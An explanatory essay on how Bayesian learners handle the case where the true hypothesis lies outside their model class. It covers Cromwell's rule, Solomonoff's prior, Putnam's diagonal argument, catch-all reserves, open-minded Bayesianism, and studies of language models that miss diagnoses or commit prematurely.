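# Reserving probability for hypotheses outside an AI system's own model class

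## When the truth is not among the hypotheses a system can state

A probabilistic learning system divides probability among a set of hypotheses and, as data arrive, shifts it toward those that predicted the data well. This procedure assumes that one of the hypotheses is true, or near enough to the truth for the purpose at hand. When none is, the system still divides all the probability among them, and it can assign almost all of it to a false one. Researchers in statistics, philosophy of science and machine learning have proposed reserving some probability for hypotheses that nobody has stated, or looking for signs that the stated ones have failed.

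### The food inspector

*New Theory about Old Evidence* (Wenmackers and Romeijn, 2016) describes a food safety inspector who wants to know whether a restaurant takes the legally required precautions against food poisoning. She orders dishes anonymously and checks each one with a test strip for a harmful strain of Salmonella. She assumes that each dish has a 1% chance of infection if the kitchen takes the precautions and a 20% chance if it doesn't, and that the strips are never wrong. All five dishes she tests come out positive.

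Each of her two views of the kitchen is a hypothesis, a statement definite enough to give a probability to each possible observation. "Each dish has a 20% chance of infection, whatever the other dishes are like" is definite enough, but "the kitchen is dirty" is not on its own. The two hypotheses make up her model class, the set of hypotheses she can state and weigh. The prior of a hypothesis is the probability she gives it before the tests, here one half for each. The likelihood of a hypothesis is the probability it gives to the data she observed. This is 0.01 to the fifth power, or one in ten billion, for the careful kitchen, and 0.2 to the fifth power, or one in 3,125, for the careless kitchen.

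Bayes' rule turns priors into posteriors, the probabilities after the data. It multiplies each prior by the likelihood and rescales the results so that they sum to one. The arithmetic is easier in odds, the ratio of one probability to another:

posterior odds = prior odds × ratio of the likelihoods

The inspector's prior odds are 1 to 1. The careless kitchen's likelihood is 3.2 million times the careful kitchen's, so she ends at 3.2 million to 1 that the kitchen neglects the precautions. Her prior hardly affects the conclusion. If she had started at 1,000 to 1 in the restaurant's favour, she would still have finished at 3,200 to 1 against it.

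Yet both hypotheses fit the results badly. A careless kitchen should produce one positive in five on average, and about 74% of the time it would produce one or none. Bayes' rule does not reveal the misfit, because the rescaling step compares the hypotheses only with each other. A small likelihood alone is not evidence against a hypothesis, since any particular sequence of twenty fair coin tosses has a probability of about one in a million. The inspector has reason to doubt both hypotheses because other results were much more probable under each of them, and because an ordinary explanation would make this result certain. The strips may be contaminated, so that every dish tests positive whatever it contains.

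| Hypothesis | Chance of a positive test per dish | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 1% | 0.5 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000003 |
| Kitchen neglects precautions | 20% | 0.5 | 0.00032 | 0.9999997 |
| Strips contaminated | 100% | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The inspector had not thought of contamination when she set her priors, and her two hypotheses already shared all of the probability. Contamination therefore had a prior of zero, and zero times any likelihood is zero. More testing would make matters worse, because with contaminated strips every further dish tests positive, and each positive multiplies the odds against the kitchen by another 20. After ten dishes, the odds would be about ten trillion to one in favor of a hypothesis under which her data had a probability of roughly one in ten million. To avoid this, she needs to reserve some probability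 for a catch-all hypothesis, the hypothesis that none of the stated ones is true.

### Missing hypotheses, missing outcomes, missing concepts

The hypothesis missing from the inspector's list, contamination, is about familiar outcomes. Strips turn positive or negative on all three accounts, and contamination only gives those outcomes new probabilities. Once someone thinks of it, it is easy to add as a new row in the table, and the other likelihoods stay as they are.

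Suppose instead that a strip turned a colour that the instructions do not mention. That outcome is missing from the model, so neither hypothesis gives it any probability. Because hypotheses get their content from the outcomes they predict, Wenmackers and Romeijn regard changes to the set of outcomes as generally more radical than changes to the set of hypotheses. Every existing likelihood needs revision. Prijatelj, Ireland and Scheirer (2025), in *Identifying Information from Observations with Uncertainty and Novelty*, describe a partial fix. A system that knows *k* symbols divides a total probability of one among them. Adding a symbol, "?", for unknown observations lets it divide that probability among *k* + 1 symbols, and the old distributions become the special case in which "?" gets zero probability. The symbol does not describe the unknown observations, so the designer still has to decide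 how much probability "?" gets and which observations count as "?". An image classifier has the same problem when it receives a picture of an animal for which it has no label.

A system may also lack a concept it needs to state a hypothesis. To state the contamination hypothesis, the inspector has to distinguish a dish that is infected from a dish that tests positive. While she trusts the strips completely, she has no use for the distinction and may well write "five infected dishes" in her notebook. Once she considers contamination, she has to change the entry to "five dishes that appear to be infected". Wenmackers and Romeijn conclude that raw data should be sacrosanct. This applies directly to anyone who builds a learning system, because a system that stores only its interpretations may have discarded data needed to assess a later hypothesis.

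The boundaries between these gaps depend on how the problem is set up. Contamination is a missing hypothesis if the notebook records strip colours, but if it records infections, a concept is missing as well. The philosopher John Earman similarly distinguished new theories that fall within the existing space of possibilities from those that alter it. Wenmackers and Romeijn find this distinction helpful but not absolute, because the same change can look mild or radical depending on how wide a space the modeller began with.

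### Realizable and misspecified model classes

A model class is realizable if it contains the truth and misspecified if it does not. Prijatelj and colleagues explain that the misspecified case is called agnostic learning in statistical learning theory, and that even the best available hypothesis then has an error above zero. *Embedded Agency* (2019), an essay on agents that are part of the world they reason about, defines realizability slightly more strictly, requiring the true environment to have nonzero prior probability. Game theorists call this a "grain of truth".

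The essay also argues that such an agent cannot expect to meet the condition. An exact model of the environment would have to include an exact model of the agent, which alone would be as big as the agent. A system much smaller than its surroundings therefore uses simplified models, so its model class is normally misspecified. Many simplifications are harmless. For example, the inspector loses nothing by ignoring the weather.

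Bayes' rule keeps one guarantee under misspecification. The combined forecast, which averages the hypotheses by their probabilities, never does much worse than the best hypothesis in the class. With two priors of one half, the inspector's combined forecast gives any sequence of results at least half the probability that her better hypothesis gives it. That is a comparison with the class she has, and it is little comfort when every member of the class predicts badly. Beyond it, *Embedded Agency* lists what can go wrong without realizability:

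- the posterior can swing back and forth forever;
- stated probabilities may not match how often things happen;
- estimates of something as simple as an average can be arbitrarily bad;
- attempts to identify causes may fail.

Statisticians have a related set of terms, which goes back to José Bernardo and Adrian Smith. Clarke, Clarke and Yu (2013), in *Prediction in M-complete Problems with Limited Sample Size*, call a problem M-closed when it is reasonable to assume that the true model is among those being considered, or that any error from its absence is negligible. In an M-complete problem, a true model exists and can be imagined, but nobody can write it down, perhaps because it is too complicated. In an M-open problem, there is no true model that anyone can imagine. Their example of an M-open problem is the collected works of Shakespeare, treated as a sequence of letters. The letters had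 a source, and a program might guess the next one better than chance, but Clarke, Clarke and Yu see no sense in modelling the mechanism that produced them.

Usage of "M-open" varies. Zulj, Jin and Magnusson (2024) remark in *Frequentist Oracle Properties of Bayesian Stacking Estimators* that statisticians do not entirely agree on where M-complete ends and M-open begins. The M-open experiments in *Dynamic Bayesian Predictive Stacking via Markovian Spatiotemporal Propagation* (2026) leave a known true model off the list of candidates. For most purposes, the distinction that matters is between M-closed and everything else, so "M-open" here means everything outside M-closed. In the M-open case, it is unclear what a prior means. A prior of one half on a hypothesis ordinarily expresses a belief that it has an even chance of being the true one, but a modeller who thinks every candidate is false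 does not hold that belief.

"Misspecified" means that a model class does not contain the truth, whereas "M-closed" means that the modeller assumes it does. The inspector is falsely certain because she treats her problem as M-closed when her model class is misspecified.

### What "model class" means for a neural network

The inspector's model class is a list of two hypotheses. A neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a large set of adjustable numbers called weights, has no such list, and people use "model class" to mean at least three different things when describing one of these networks.

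A system's model class may mean all the functions that its weights can represent, where a function takes an input, such as a stretch of text, to an output, such as probabilities for the next word. This set can be enormous. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (2026) cites the "universal approximation theorems", by which neural networks can approximate arbitrary functions. But a particular design can still have hard limits. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025) gives the example of trigram models, which were used in the 1980s and 1990s and predicted each word from the two before it. Suppose two sentences, one about a woman and one about a man, both break off after "was completely out of". The first should continue with "her mind" and the second with "his mind". A trigram model uses only "out of" in both cases, so across the two sentences it errs at least half the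 time, and no amount of data will help. The paper distinguishes this failure from that of a model that could represent the right function but fits it poorly.

Others mean the functions that training actually reaches. Wilson (2025), in *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, describes neural networks as combining a very flexible set of possible solutions with a soft preference for simple ones. The paper's example is a polynomial that can include many high-order terms, with a growing penalty for using them. If the data lie on a straight line, the fit is a straight line, but the curve can still bend to fit later data. The important difference from the inspector's case is that no solution has a prior of zero. Still, research surveyed in *Revisiting the Volume Hypothesis* (2026) finds that common designs and training methods strongly favor simple functions and give complex ones exponentially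 less weight. A network may therefore be able to represent a complicated truth and yet be very unlikely to learn it from a realistic amount of data.

In the narrowest sense, the hypotheses a system can state are the answers its interface permits. A classifier with ten labels returns one of the ten, whatever its weights could represent. In *Quantifying and Mitigating Premature Closure in Frontier LLMs*, Handler, Bedi and Shah (2026) removed the correct choice from 500 multiple-choice medical questions, and five leading language models still picked one of the remaining choices 55% to 81% of the time. Choosing an option when none is right is a false commitment, and declining to choose is abstention.

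### Hypotheses that a language model does not raise

A large language model, the kind of network behind a chatbot, can put almost any hypothesis into words, but when it misses the truth, the reason is often that it never brought up the right one. *Information-seeking failures of large language models in agentic clinical reasoning* (2026) describes a case in which a model immediately diagnosed septic shock from pneumonia without requesting any laboratory tests. The patient had acute leukemia. The model listed no alternative diagnoses, although it had been told in its instructions that the cases came from hematology, the medicine of blood diseases.

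Such failures seem to be common. A language model sorted the diagnostic errors in *Simulating Viva Voce Examinations to Evaluate Clinical Reasoning in Large Language Models* (2025), classifying 348 as inappropriate hypothesis generation, 291 as settling on a diagnosis too early and 90 as inadequate investigations. The counts are rough because they depend on how the model classified each error, but the first two are each more than three times the third.

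In *HypoSpace*, Chen, Lin and colleagues (2025) used problems where they could list every admissible answer, and measured how many of those answers models proposed. In one task, a model sees which parts of a small network respond when an experimenter disturbs each part, and has to propose causal diagrams that fit. When 160 diagrams fitted, every proposal from GPT-5, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Grok 4 was valid, but the models found only 58% to 72% of the 160. On smaller versions of the task they had found 99% or more. Newer models have since replaced all three, so the percentages are dated, but the shortfall has a general cause. If a model produces a given hypothesis with probability *p* on each attempt, the chance that it appears at least once in *N* attempts is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. For *p* = 0.001 and *N* = 160, that is about 15%.

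More attempts did not reliably help. On a task with logical formulas, tripling the number of attempts left the results of two models about the same and worsened those of a third. With the ordinary prompt, none of seven models found any of the admissible formulas with more than three operators. Four of them found some when asked for formulas of each complexity in turn, so those four had been able to produce such formulas.

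A system that can raise a hypothesis may still be unable to test it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (Gogleva, Charman and colleagues, 2026) gave seven language models the records of experiments on simulated organisms with 20 genes and one hidden fault. When the models also received two candidate faults and the result each predicted for every experiment, they identified the true fault in 88% to 100% of cases. When they received the same two candidates without the predictions, accuracy fell to between 51% and 74%. If a model can name a fault but cannot work out its consequences, the fault is not yet a hypothesis in the sense used for the inspector, because it assigns no probability to the observations.

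A designer who accepts that the truth may not be among the system's hypotheses has to decide how much probability to reserve for that possibility. The system then needs a way to detect when the data no longer fit any hypothesis it can state, and sound rules for drawing conclusions and acting in the meantime. Designers of language models must also train them to leave room for an answer that nobody has offered, and test whether they do.

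## Avoiding zero probabilities, and why that is not enough

The food inspector could not learn that her test strips were contaminated, because contamination had a prior probability of zero. In *The Bayesian Approach to Statistics*, Lindley (1980) proposed that if a quantity can take only finitely many values, each value should have a prior probability above zero. He called this Cromwell's rule, after Oliver Cromwell, who in 1650 asked the Church of Scotland to "think it possible you may be mistaken".

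Cromwell's rule follows from Bayes' theorem, which multiplies the prior by the likelihood and so leaves a prior of zero at zero whatever the data. A prior of one is just as rigid, because it leaves zero for every rival. Lindley's best-known example, reproduced in Statistics How To's *Cromwell's Rule*, is the hypothesis that the moon is made of green cheese. Lindley advised giving it a little probability, perhaps one in a million, because otherwise even "an army of astronauts returning with samples of the said cheese" could not raise it above zero.

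### How fast a small prior recovers

A probability of one in a million is very different from zero. If each new observation is ten times as probable when the hypothesis is true as when it is false, each one multiplies the odds by ten.

| Observations | Odds for the hypothesis | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 to 999,999 | 0.0001% |
| 3 | about 1 to 1,000 | 0.1% |
| 6 | about 1 to 1 | 50% |
| 7 | about 10 to 1 | 91% |
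| 9 | about 1,000 to 1 | 99.9% |

A prior of one in a trillion would reach even odds after twelve observations instead of six. The delay grows with the number of zeros after the decimal point, so even a very small prior can recover in reasonable time, but a prior of exactly zero never recovers. Arbital's *Empirical probabilities are not exactly 0 or 1* explains this using log odds, the logarithm of the odds. On that scale, each observation in the table adds one to a starting value of −6, whereas a probability of zero is at minus infinity.

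If the inspector had given contaminated strips a probability of one in a million at the start, a careless kitchen would still have been 160 times as probable after five positive dishes. But each further positive is five times as probable with contaminated strips as with a careless kitchen. Contamination would have become the more probable explanation at the ninth positive dish and reached about 95% at the tenth.

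### Logical truths and continuous quantities

Understanding Uncertainty's *Cromwell's Law* says never to give an event a probability of one unless logic shows it to be true, or zero unless logic shows it to be false. Lindley's example of this exception for logic is the millionth digit of pi, which a long and accurate calculation can settle. Arbital notes that some people would extend the rule to logical facts. There is a practical case for doing so, since a system that has not done the calculation can do no better than give each digit a one in ten chance, and a system that has done it may have made a mistake.

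*Bayesian learning* (de Heide, 2021) calls a prior regular if it gives every hypothesis in the set a probability above zero. No prior can be regular over a continuous quantity such as the bias of a coin, which can be any number between zero and one. At most ten competing hypotheses can each have a probability of one tenth or more, at most a hundred can each have one hundredth or more, and so on. All the hypotheses with positive probability can therefore be put in a numbered list. There are too many numbers between zero and one to fit in such a list, even an infinite one, so almost all possible biases must get a probability of zero.

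Lindley suggested a weaker requirement, that the prior density should nowhere be zero. Every interval of biases, however narrow, then has some probability, and data can concentrate belief around the true value. This is enough for estimating a bias but not for confirming an exact law, as Hutter (2007), in *On Universal Prediction and Bayesian Confirmation*, shows with ravens. Suppose that the fraction of ravens that are black could be anything from zero to one, with a uniform prior. After *n* black ravens and no others, the probability that the next *k* are also black is

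(*n* + 1) / (*n* + *k* + 1)

If the prior is spread evenly over the possible fractions of ravens that are black, then after 100 black ravens the probability that the next one is black is 99%, but the probability that the next 10,000 are all black is only 1%. The probability that an endless series of ravens is all black is zero, and no number of observations will raise it. If the prior instead puts a probability of one half on the fraction being exactly one, and spreads the rest evenly, 100 black ravens raise the probability that all ravens are black to 99%. This works, but somebody has to choose the exact value in advance. Other values, such as one half for a fair coin, also deserve a positive probability of their own, and Hutter treats the set of all numbers that a computer program can calculate as the natural place to stop.

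### A regular prior on an incomplete list

The inspector's prior was regular, yet neither of her hypotheses was true. Cromwell's rule can be applied only to possibilities that somebody has included.

Lindley was aware of this and gave a series of examples. A scientist who is certain that a coin is fair will still give heads a probability of one half after 100 tails in a row. Allowing the bias to vary solves that problem, but if heads and tails strictly alternate, the scientist will keep giving heads a probability of about one half even when the next toss is obvious. A model in which each toss depends on the one before can learn the alternation, but it handles a repeating pattern of three badly. A model in which each toss depends on the previous two can learn that pattern too, and so on. Each model gives zero density to possibilities that the next one includes.

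The scientist cannot rely on a sense of being well calibrated either. A forecaster is calibrated if, for instance, events given a 70% probability happen 70% of the time. Lindley cites a result by the statistician Philip Dawid that every Bayesian expects, with probability one, to be calibrated. The scientist who is certain that the coin is fair also expects to be calibrated, because that expectation is calculated from the same probabilities that exclude a biased coin.

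Lindley's practical advice was to work with a simple model, give it a probability near one, and be ready to abandon it when the data look wrong. That requires an alternative model. In another of Lindley's examples, a sequence has a one in every prime-numbered place and a zero everywhere else. Lindley thought that the scientist would have no reasonable alternative model and could only record that something unusual had happened. A catch-all hypothesis would give some probability to the unlisted hypotheses without describing them. The more ambitious response is to list every hypothesis, including prime-number patterns.

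### Solomonoff's prior

Ray Solomonoff, a founder of the mathematical theory of complexity, proposed such a list in 1964. It contains every computable hypothesis, meaning every hypothesis whose probabilities a computer program can calculate. Each program is a finite string of symbols, so the programs can be numbered and a regular prior over them is possible. In Hutter's presentation, a hypothesis whose shortest program is *K* bits long has the prior

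2^(−*K*)

Each extra bit in a program's length halves its prior, so a 20-bit program has a prior of about one in a million. No program is the beginning of another, so the priors sum to at most one. The learner predicts by averaging the forecasts of all the hypotheses, weighted by their current probabilities.

Sterkenburg (2026) explains in *Solomonoff Induction* that if the data come from any computable probability distribution, the learner's forecasts converge to the true probabilities with probability one. To see why, suppose the data are the prime-number sequence and the shortest program for it is 100 bits long. That program predicts every symbol with certainty, so the combined forecast always gives the sequence so far a probability of at least 2^(−100). This probability is the product of the forecasts for the individual symbols, so it falls by at least half whenever the learner gives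 the actual next symbol a probability of one half or less. That can happen at most 100 times, however long the sequence runs.

The guarantee limits the total error but does not limit when the errors occur. The limit grows with the length of the world's shortest description, so it is large for a world that takes a billion bits to describe. That length also depends on the programming language used for the description. Translating between two general-purpose languages adds only a fixed number of bits, but that number can be as large as one likes. Hutter accepts that predictions for short sequences can therefore be arbitrary.

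If we could get the guarantee in practice, we would have little need for a reserve. Hutter points out that the class already includes hypotheses nobody has named, so in theory a learner never has to add any. The inspector's list would have included contamination before she thought of it. Rathmanner and Hutter (2011) suggest in *A Philosophical Treatise of Universal Induction* that the problem of formalizing optimal inductive inference is arguably solved.

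One objection is that the world may not be computable. Hutter doubts that this matters, since nobody has found a physical system that no program could simulate, but also offers an argument that does not depend on this. If a coin's bias is a number that no program can calculate, the exact bias is not on Solomonoff's list. But the list does include a simple computable rule for predicting the coin, which Pierre-Simon Laplace derived from a uniform prior. After *h* heads in *n* tosses, Laplace's rule gives heads a probability of (*h* + 1)/(*n* + 2). The combined forecast therefore gives every sequence of tosses at least a fixed fraction of the probability that Laplace's rule gives it, and over a long run it predicts almost as well.

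The same reasoning covers any environment in which some computable predictor does well. It applies the guarantee that still holds for Bayes' rule under misspecification to a class so large that its best member is often very good. If every computable predictor does badly, the guarantee does not ensure good predictions.

### Putnam's diagonal argument

The philosopher Hilary Putnam had argued in 1963 that no learning machine could be universal. The target was Rudolf Carnap's inductive logic, an attempt to define how strongly any body of evidence supports any prediction. Putnam set two conditions. The learner should eventually detect every computable pattern, and the learner should itself be computable, since otherwise nobody could use it. Sterkenburg, in *Putnam's Diagonal Argument and the Impossibility of a Universal Learning Machine*, gives a simplified proof that no learner meets both:

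1. Take any computable learner, a program that reads a finite sequence of zeros and ones and returns a probability that the next symbol is a one.
2. Run it before there are any data. If it gives a one more than 50%, write a zero. Otherwise, write a one.
3. Run it on the sequence written so far, choose the next symbol in the same way, and continue forever.
4. These instructions are themselves a program, so the resulting sequence is a computable pattern.
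5. The learner never gives the symbol that actually comes next more than 50%, so it never detects the pattern.

Applying the procedure to Laplace's rule produces strict alternation, the pattern that Lindley's scientist failed to learn. The rule starts by giving a 1 a probability of 1/2, so the first symbol is a 1. It then gives another 1 a probability of 2/3, so the second symbol is a 0. The probability returns to 1/2, so the third symbol is a 1. Adding alternation to the list of hypotheses helps only temporarily, because the improved learner is also a program and the same procedure produces a new sequence that it cannot learn.

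Solomonoff's learner detects every computable pattern, so it must fail the other condition. No program can compute the average over all computable hypotheses. Leonid Levin enlarged the class to include programs that may stop producing output, and this larger class contains its own average. A computer can approximate the probability that the average gives to a whole sequence, with estimates that only rise toward the right value. But forecasting the next symbol requires dividing one such probability by another, and estimates of the ratio can rise or fall with no indication of how close they are to the right value.

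Anyone who wants a forecast has to stop the calculation at some point. Sterkenburg argues that if a computable rule decides when to stop, the whole procedure is a computable learner and Putnam's argument applies to it. Without such a rule, nobody has a procedure to follow. *A Dilemma for Solomonoff Prediction* (2022) adds that no computable approximation keeps the long-run behavior of Solomonoff's priors. This also weakens the usual answer to the worry about the choice of programming language, which is that the choice stops mattering in the long run.

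Both theorems are correct. Solomonoff's approach shows that a single prior can cover all computable hypotheses if nobody has to calculate with it, but Putnam's argument shows that every learner anyone can build will miss some computable pattern. Hutter and Sterkenburg disagree about whether the uncomputable ideal is a useful guide. Hutter recommends it as a "gold standard" for practical methods to approximate. Sterkenburg replies that any computable method counts as an approximation under some choice of programming language and computing limits, so the advice amounts to including as many hypotheses as possible. Sterkenburg's position is more useful to a designer because it directs attention to what a particular system leaves out.

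### A learner inside the world it predicts

Putnam's sequence is produced by running the learner and doing the opposite of what it predicts. Something similar can happen without this contrivance when a learner's forecasts affect what it is trying to predict. Suppose an app publishes the probability of a traffic jam on a certain road. If the figure is above 50%, drivers avoid the road and it stays clear. Otherwise they take it, and it jams. Whatever the app publishes, it gives the actual outcome a probability of no more than 50%.

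Listing the right hypothesis does not help here. "Drivers do the opposite of what the forecast suggests" is true, but it gives a jam no definite probability until the forecast is fixed, and the forecast is supposed to be an average over hypotheses including this one. The problem is less severe if drivers respond gradually, because some forecast then remains correct after they react to it, although the app still has to find it.

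*Embedded Agency* argued that an agent is too small to hold an exact model of a world that contains it. More computing power would not solve this problem for Solomonoff's learner. No program can compute its forecasts, so a world that reacts to them may not be computable either, and the convergence guarantee would then not apply. Hutter's argument for non-computable environments still holds, but it can guarantee very little. If the world always does the opposite of what Solomonoff's learner forecasts, the learner does no better than coin-tossing, and no computable predictor can do much better than the learner. A complete list of computable hypotheses therefore does not ensure that an agent predicts well, although this does not show that every agent that is part of its world must predict badly. To address this, infra-Bayesian theories allow hypotheses that describe only part of the environment.

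### Hypotheses that arrive from outside

Putnam's preferred method takes hypotheses as scientists propose them and accepts the earliest one that fits all the data so far. If someone ever proposes the true computable hypothesis, the method will eventually accept and keep it. Putnam counted this as an advantage over Carnap's approach, which had no place for new theories.

Sterkenburg, following the philosophers Kevin Kelly, Cory Juhl and Clark Glymour, answers that the method's success depends on the proposals. If a program generates them, the method as a whole is computable and, like any other computable method, misses some pattern. If they come from outside, a Bayesian learner could use them too. For every computable pattern, there is a computable Bayesian learner that would detect it if someone put the right hypothesis on its list.

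Standard Bayesian learning, however, cannot add hypotheses to the list once learning has begun. As de Heide describes it, a hypothesis formulated later starts with a probability of zero and stays at zero, as contamination did for the inspector.

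## Adding a catch-all hypothesis and updating it

In a discussion published in 1962, the statistician George Barnard argued that nobody can list every hypothesis that might explain a set of data. Probabilities have to sum to one over all the possibilities, so Barnard thought that probabilities assigned to an incomplete list had no proper basis. Leonard Savage, a leading advocate of Bayesian methods, replied that the list can always be completed by adding "something else". *G.A. Barnard*, a post on the blog Error Statistics, reproduces the exchange.

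Savage's extra entry is a catch-all hypothesis. It would have let the food inspector reserve some probability for explanations she had not yet thought of, such as contaminated strips. But Barnard asked how probable it is that a penny lands heads, given "something else". Nobody can say, because "something else" does not describe the penny. A catch-all gives no definite probability to the observations, so it is not a hypothesis in the strict sense. Savage conceded that its likelihood would be vague, and thought that the reserve, the probability of the catch-all itself, would usually be very small.

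Savage's example was the melting point of californium, a radioactive metal. Asking for the melting point assumes that there is one, but californium might turn straight into gas or soften gradually like glass. A chemist can still calculate a posterior for the melting point on the assumption that it exists, without needing the probability that it doesn't or the thermometer readings to expect in that case.

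Lindley, who also took part, thought that every posterior should be read this way, as conditional on the truth being among the stated hypotheses. Maurice Bartlett objected that a hypothesis proposed tomorrow would then have a probability of zero today and a positive one tomorrow. Lindley answered that its probability today was some part of a reserve, ε. Barnard pointed out that ε could be anything up to one, and that "choice of letter has an emotional significance", since mathematicians normally use ε for something tiny.

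Barnard also doubted that conditional probabilities from different lists of hypotheses are comparable. Suppose a statistician considers different alternatives for each of two pennies and concludes that each has a one in three chance of being fair. Lindley was prepared to bet at 2 to 1 in both cases. Barnard replied that this makes sense only if the condition, that the list contains the true hypothesis, is known to hold. I. J. Good suggested a conditional bet, which is off if the condition fails. That works for a bet, but an inspector who has closed a restaurant cannot undo the closure if the true hypothesis turns out to be missing from her list.

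### What an unknown likelihood spoils

Write *r* for the reserve and *x* for the catch-all's likelihood. For a stated hypothesis, let *L* be its likelihood and *p* its prior on the assumption that the truth is on the list. Let *S* be the sum of *pL* over all the stated hypotheses. Bayes' rule then gives

posterior of a stated hypothesis = (1 − *r*)*pL* / ((1 − *r*)*S* + *rx*)

The unknown *x* appears in the denominator, so it affects every posterior. For the inspector's five positive dishes, *S* is about 0.00016. Even if she settles on a reserve of 1%, her conclusion about the kitchen depends almost entirely on *x*:

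| Catch-all's likelihood, *x* | Posterior of careless kitchen | Posterior of catch-all |
|---|---|---|
| 0.0001 | 99.4% | 0.6% |
| 0.01 | 61% | 39% |
| 1 | 1.6% | 98.4% |

A designer can choose a stand-in value for *x*, but then the answer depends on that choice.

The ratio between the probabilities of two stated hypotheses doesn't depend on *r* or *x*. Both probabilities have the same denominator and the same factor (1 − *r*), which cancel, leaving the ratio of one *pL* to the other. The careless kitchen therefore remains 3.2 million times as probable as the careful one. Barnard accepted this but thought it wasn't enough, because likelihoods alone already compare one hypothesis with another. Probability was supposed to add the odds on a hypothesis against "the rest of the universe", and those odds can't be known because they depend on *x*.

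### Taking new hypotheses out of the reserve

In the philosopher Abner Shimony's 1970 account of scientific reasoning, scientists divide probability among the hypotheses that somebody has seriously proposed and a catch-all for the rest, and they revise the list as new proposals arrive. Shimony traced the idea to Putnam and advised against giving the catch-all a numerical probability.

In 1992, Earman described how a new theory could get its prior. Scientists "shave off" part of the catch-all's probability and give it to the new theory, leaving the probabilities of the older theories unchanged. Earman was not satisfied with this, partly because later theories get ever smaller shares, and he feared that a theory might eventually start too low to have a real chance. For example, if the reserve starts at 10% and each new theory takes half of what is left, the first gets 5%, the second 2.5% and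 the tenth about 0.01%.

Evidence can quickly make up for the handicap of a low prior. The tenth theory needs only nine more observations than the first to overcome its later start, if each of them is twice as probable under that theory as under its rivals. Earman also objects that shaving does not describe scientific revolutions well. This is harder to answer with arithmetic, because a revolution may change the outcomes and concepts as well as the list of theories.

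Wenmackers and Romeijn turned these ideas into explicit update rules, which they call open-minded Bayesianism. In the vocal version, the learner keeps *r* and *x* in every formula as symbols without values. When someone proposes a new hypothesis, the learner:

1. takes a prior for it out of *r*, as though this had happened before any data arrived;
2. calculates its likelihood on all the data so far;
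3. applies Bayes' rule to the longer list, with a smaller reserve and a new unknown likelihood for the remaining catch-all.

The silent version drops the symbols and makes every probability conditional on the current list. The learner gives the new hypothesis a posterior, *q*, directly, and scales down the others to make room:

new posterior of an old hypothesis = (1 − *q*) × its previous posterior

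Both versions preserve the ratios between the old hypotheses. Wenmackers and Romeijn find the vocal version cumbersome and worry that the silent one leaves *q* so unconstrained that old evidence might not affect it. They recommend a hybrid, in which the learner uses the silent version while the list of hypotheses is fixed and the vocal version whenever the list changes. They accept that the resulting beliefs are conditional on the list containing the truth, and that the learner never finds out how probable that is.

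They also have an answer to Earman, since nobody can say that a reserve with no definite value is running low. Sterkenburg and de Heide (2021), in *On the truth-convergence of open-minded Bayesianism*, question whether such a reserve constrains anything. A new hypothesis cannot take more than *r* if *r* has a value that the learner doesn't know, but if *r* has no value, it is unclear what stops the learner from shaving off any amount. The difference matters for the inspector, who can give contamination the same prior as each of her first two hypotheses only if her original reserve was more than one third.

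### The contaminated strips join the list

With equal priors on all three hypotheses, the inspector's five positive dishes give this result:

| Hypothesis | Prior | Likelihood of five positives | Posterior |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kitchen takes precautions | 1/3 | 0.0000000001 | 0.0000000001 |
| Kitchen neglects precautions | 1/3 | 0.00032 | 0.0003 |
| Strips contaminated | 1/3 | 1 | 0.9997 |

Contamination is now 3,125 times as probable as the careless kitchen, which seemed practically certain a moment earlier, even though she has ordered no more food. This is how Wenmackers and Romeijn deal with the "problem of old evidence", which the philosopher Clark Glymour raised in 1980. Under the standard rules, data that a learner has already taken into account cannot raise the probability of any hypothesis again, yet scientists often count a known fact in favor of a theory invented later.

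The equal priors do not matter much here. If the inspector had reserved 1% and given half of it to contamination, contamination would still have a probability of about 97% among the three. A greater weakness is that 0.9997 is the probability that the strips were contaminated only assuming that one of the three hypotheses is true. Suppose she remembers that all five dishes came with the same mayonnaise, and that an infected batch would have made them all test positive. With equal priors on four hypotheses, contaminated strips and infected mayonnaise each end up with a probability just below one half.

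Under the silent rule, she could have skipped the calculation and declared that contamination now had a posterior of one half. Sterkenburg and de Heide point out that this is equivalent to choosing some prior and updating it on the data, provided the new hypothesis does not rule out the data. Here, a posterior of one half corresponds to a prior of about 1 in 6,250. Starting from a prior makes the assumption visible, but it does not restrict which prior she can choose.

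### Whether the learner still finds the truth

If a standard Bayesian's list of hypotheses includes the true one, its forecasts will, with probability one, converge to those of the true hypothesis. Sterkenburg and de Heide asked whether an open-minded Bayesian has the same guarantee once somebody has proposed the true hypothesis. Every version does if only finitely many hypotheses arrive, because after the last arrival the learner is a standard Bayesian with a fixed list. The guarantee can fail if false hypotheses keep arriving forever.

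The silent rule can fail even when the true hypothesis is on the list. Suppose a source produces a 1 with probability 90% at each step, and the list includes this hypothesis. Someone repeatedly proposes a new hypothesis under which the next symbol is certain to be a 0, and the learner gives each new hypothesis a posterior of 20%. Each time, the learner's forecast for a 0 is at least 20%, when it should be 10%. The rule allows this to continue forever.

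Sterkenburg and de Heide prove that a limited reserve does not solve the problem, even though the newcomers' priors would have to shrink. Their counterexample relies on hypotheses that overfit, meaning that they are built to match the past data too closely. Consider a fair coin after 30 tosses. The true hypothesis gives the observed sequence a probability of about one in a billion, while a newcomer that specifies that sequence gives it a probability of one. Even if the newcomer's prior is only one in a million, it ends up about 1,000 times as probable as the true hypothesis. If it also gives heads a 90% chance on the next toss, the learner will forecast close to 90%. The newcomer soon loses its lead if its later forecasts are bad, but another can replace it after a long enough wait.

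Late theories can get too much probability, because people could fit them to the data before testing them. In this respect, the problem is the opposite of the one Earman worried about.

Sterkenburg and de Heide's "forward-looking" remedy comes from research on learners that combine expert forecasts. When the learner adds a hypothesis, it sets that hypothesis's likelihood on past data equal to the probability its own successive forecasts gave those data. The new hypothesis therefore starts with a posterior equal to its prior, which can rise only through new observations. Because the priors come out of a limited reserve, all the added hypotheses together can take only a limited amount of weight from the true one. The combined forecast therefore keeps a fixed "grain of truth", which is enough for convergence.

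| Rule for adding hypotheses | Finitely many additions | Endless additions |
|---|---|---|
| Silent | converges | can fail |
| Silent, with a retroactive prior | converges | can fail |
| Hybrid, with a limited reserve | converges | can fail |
| Forward-looking, with a limited reserve | converges | converges for the next observation |

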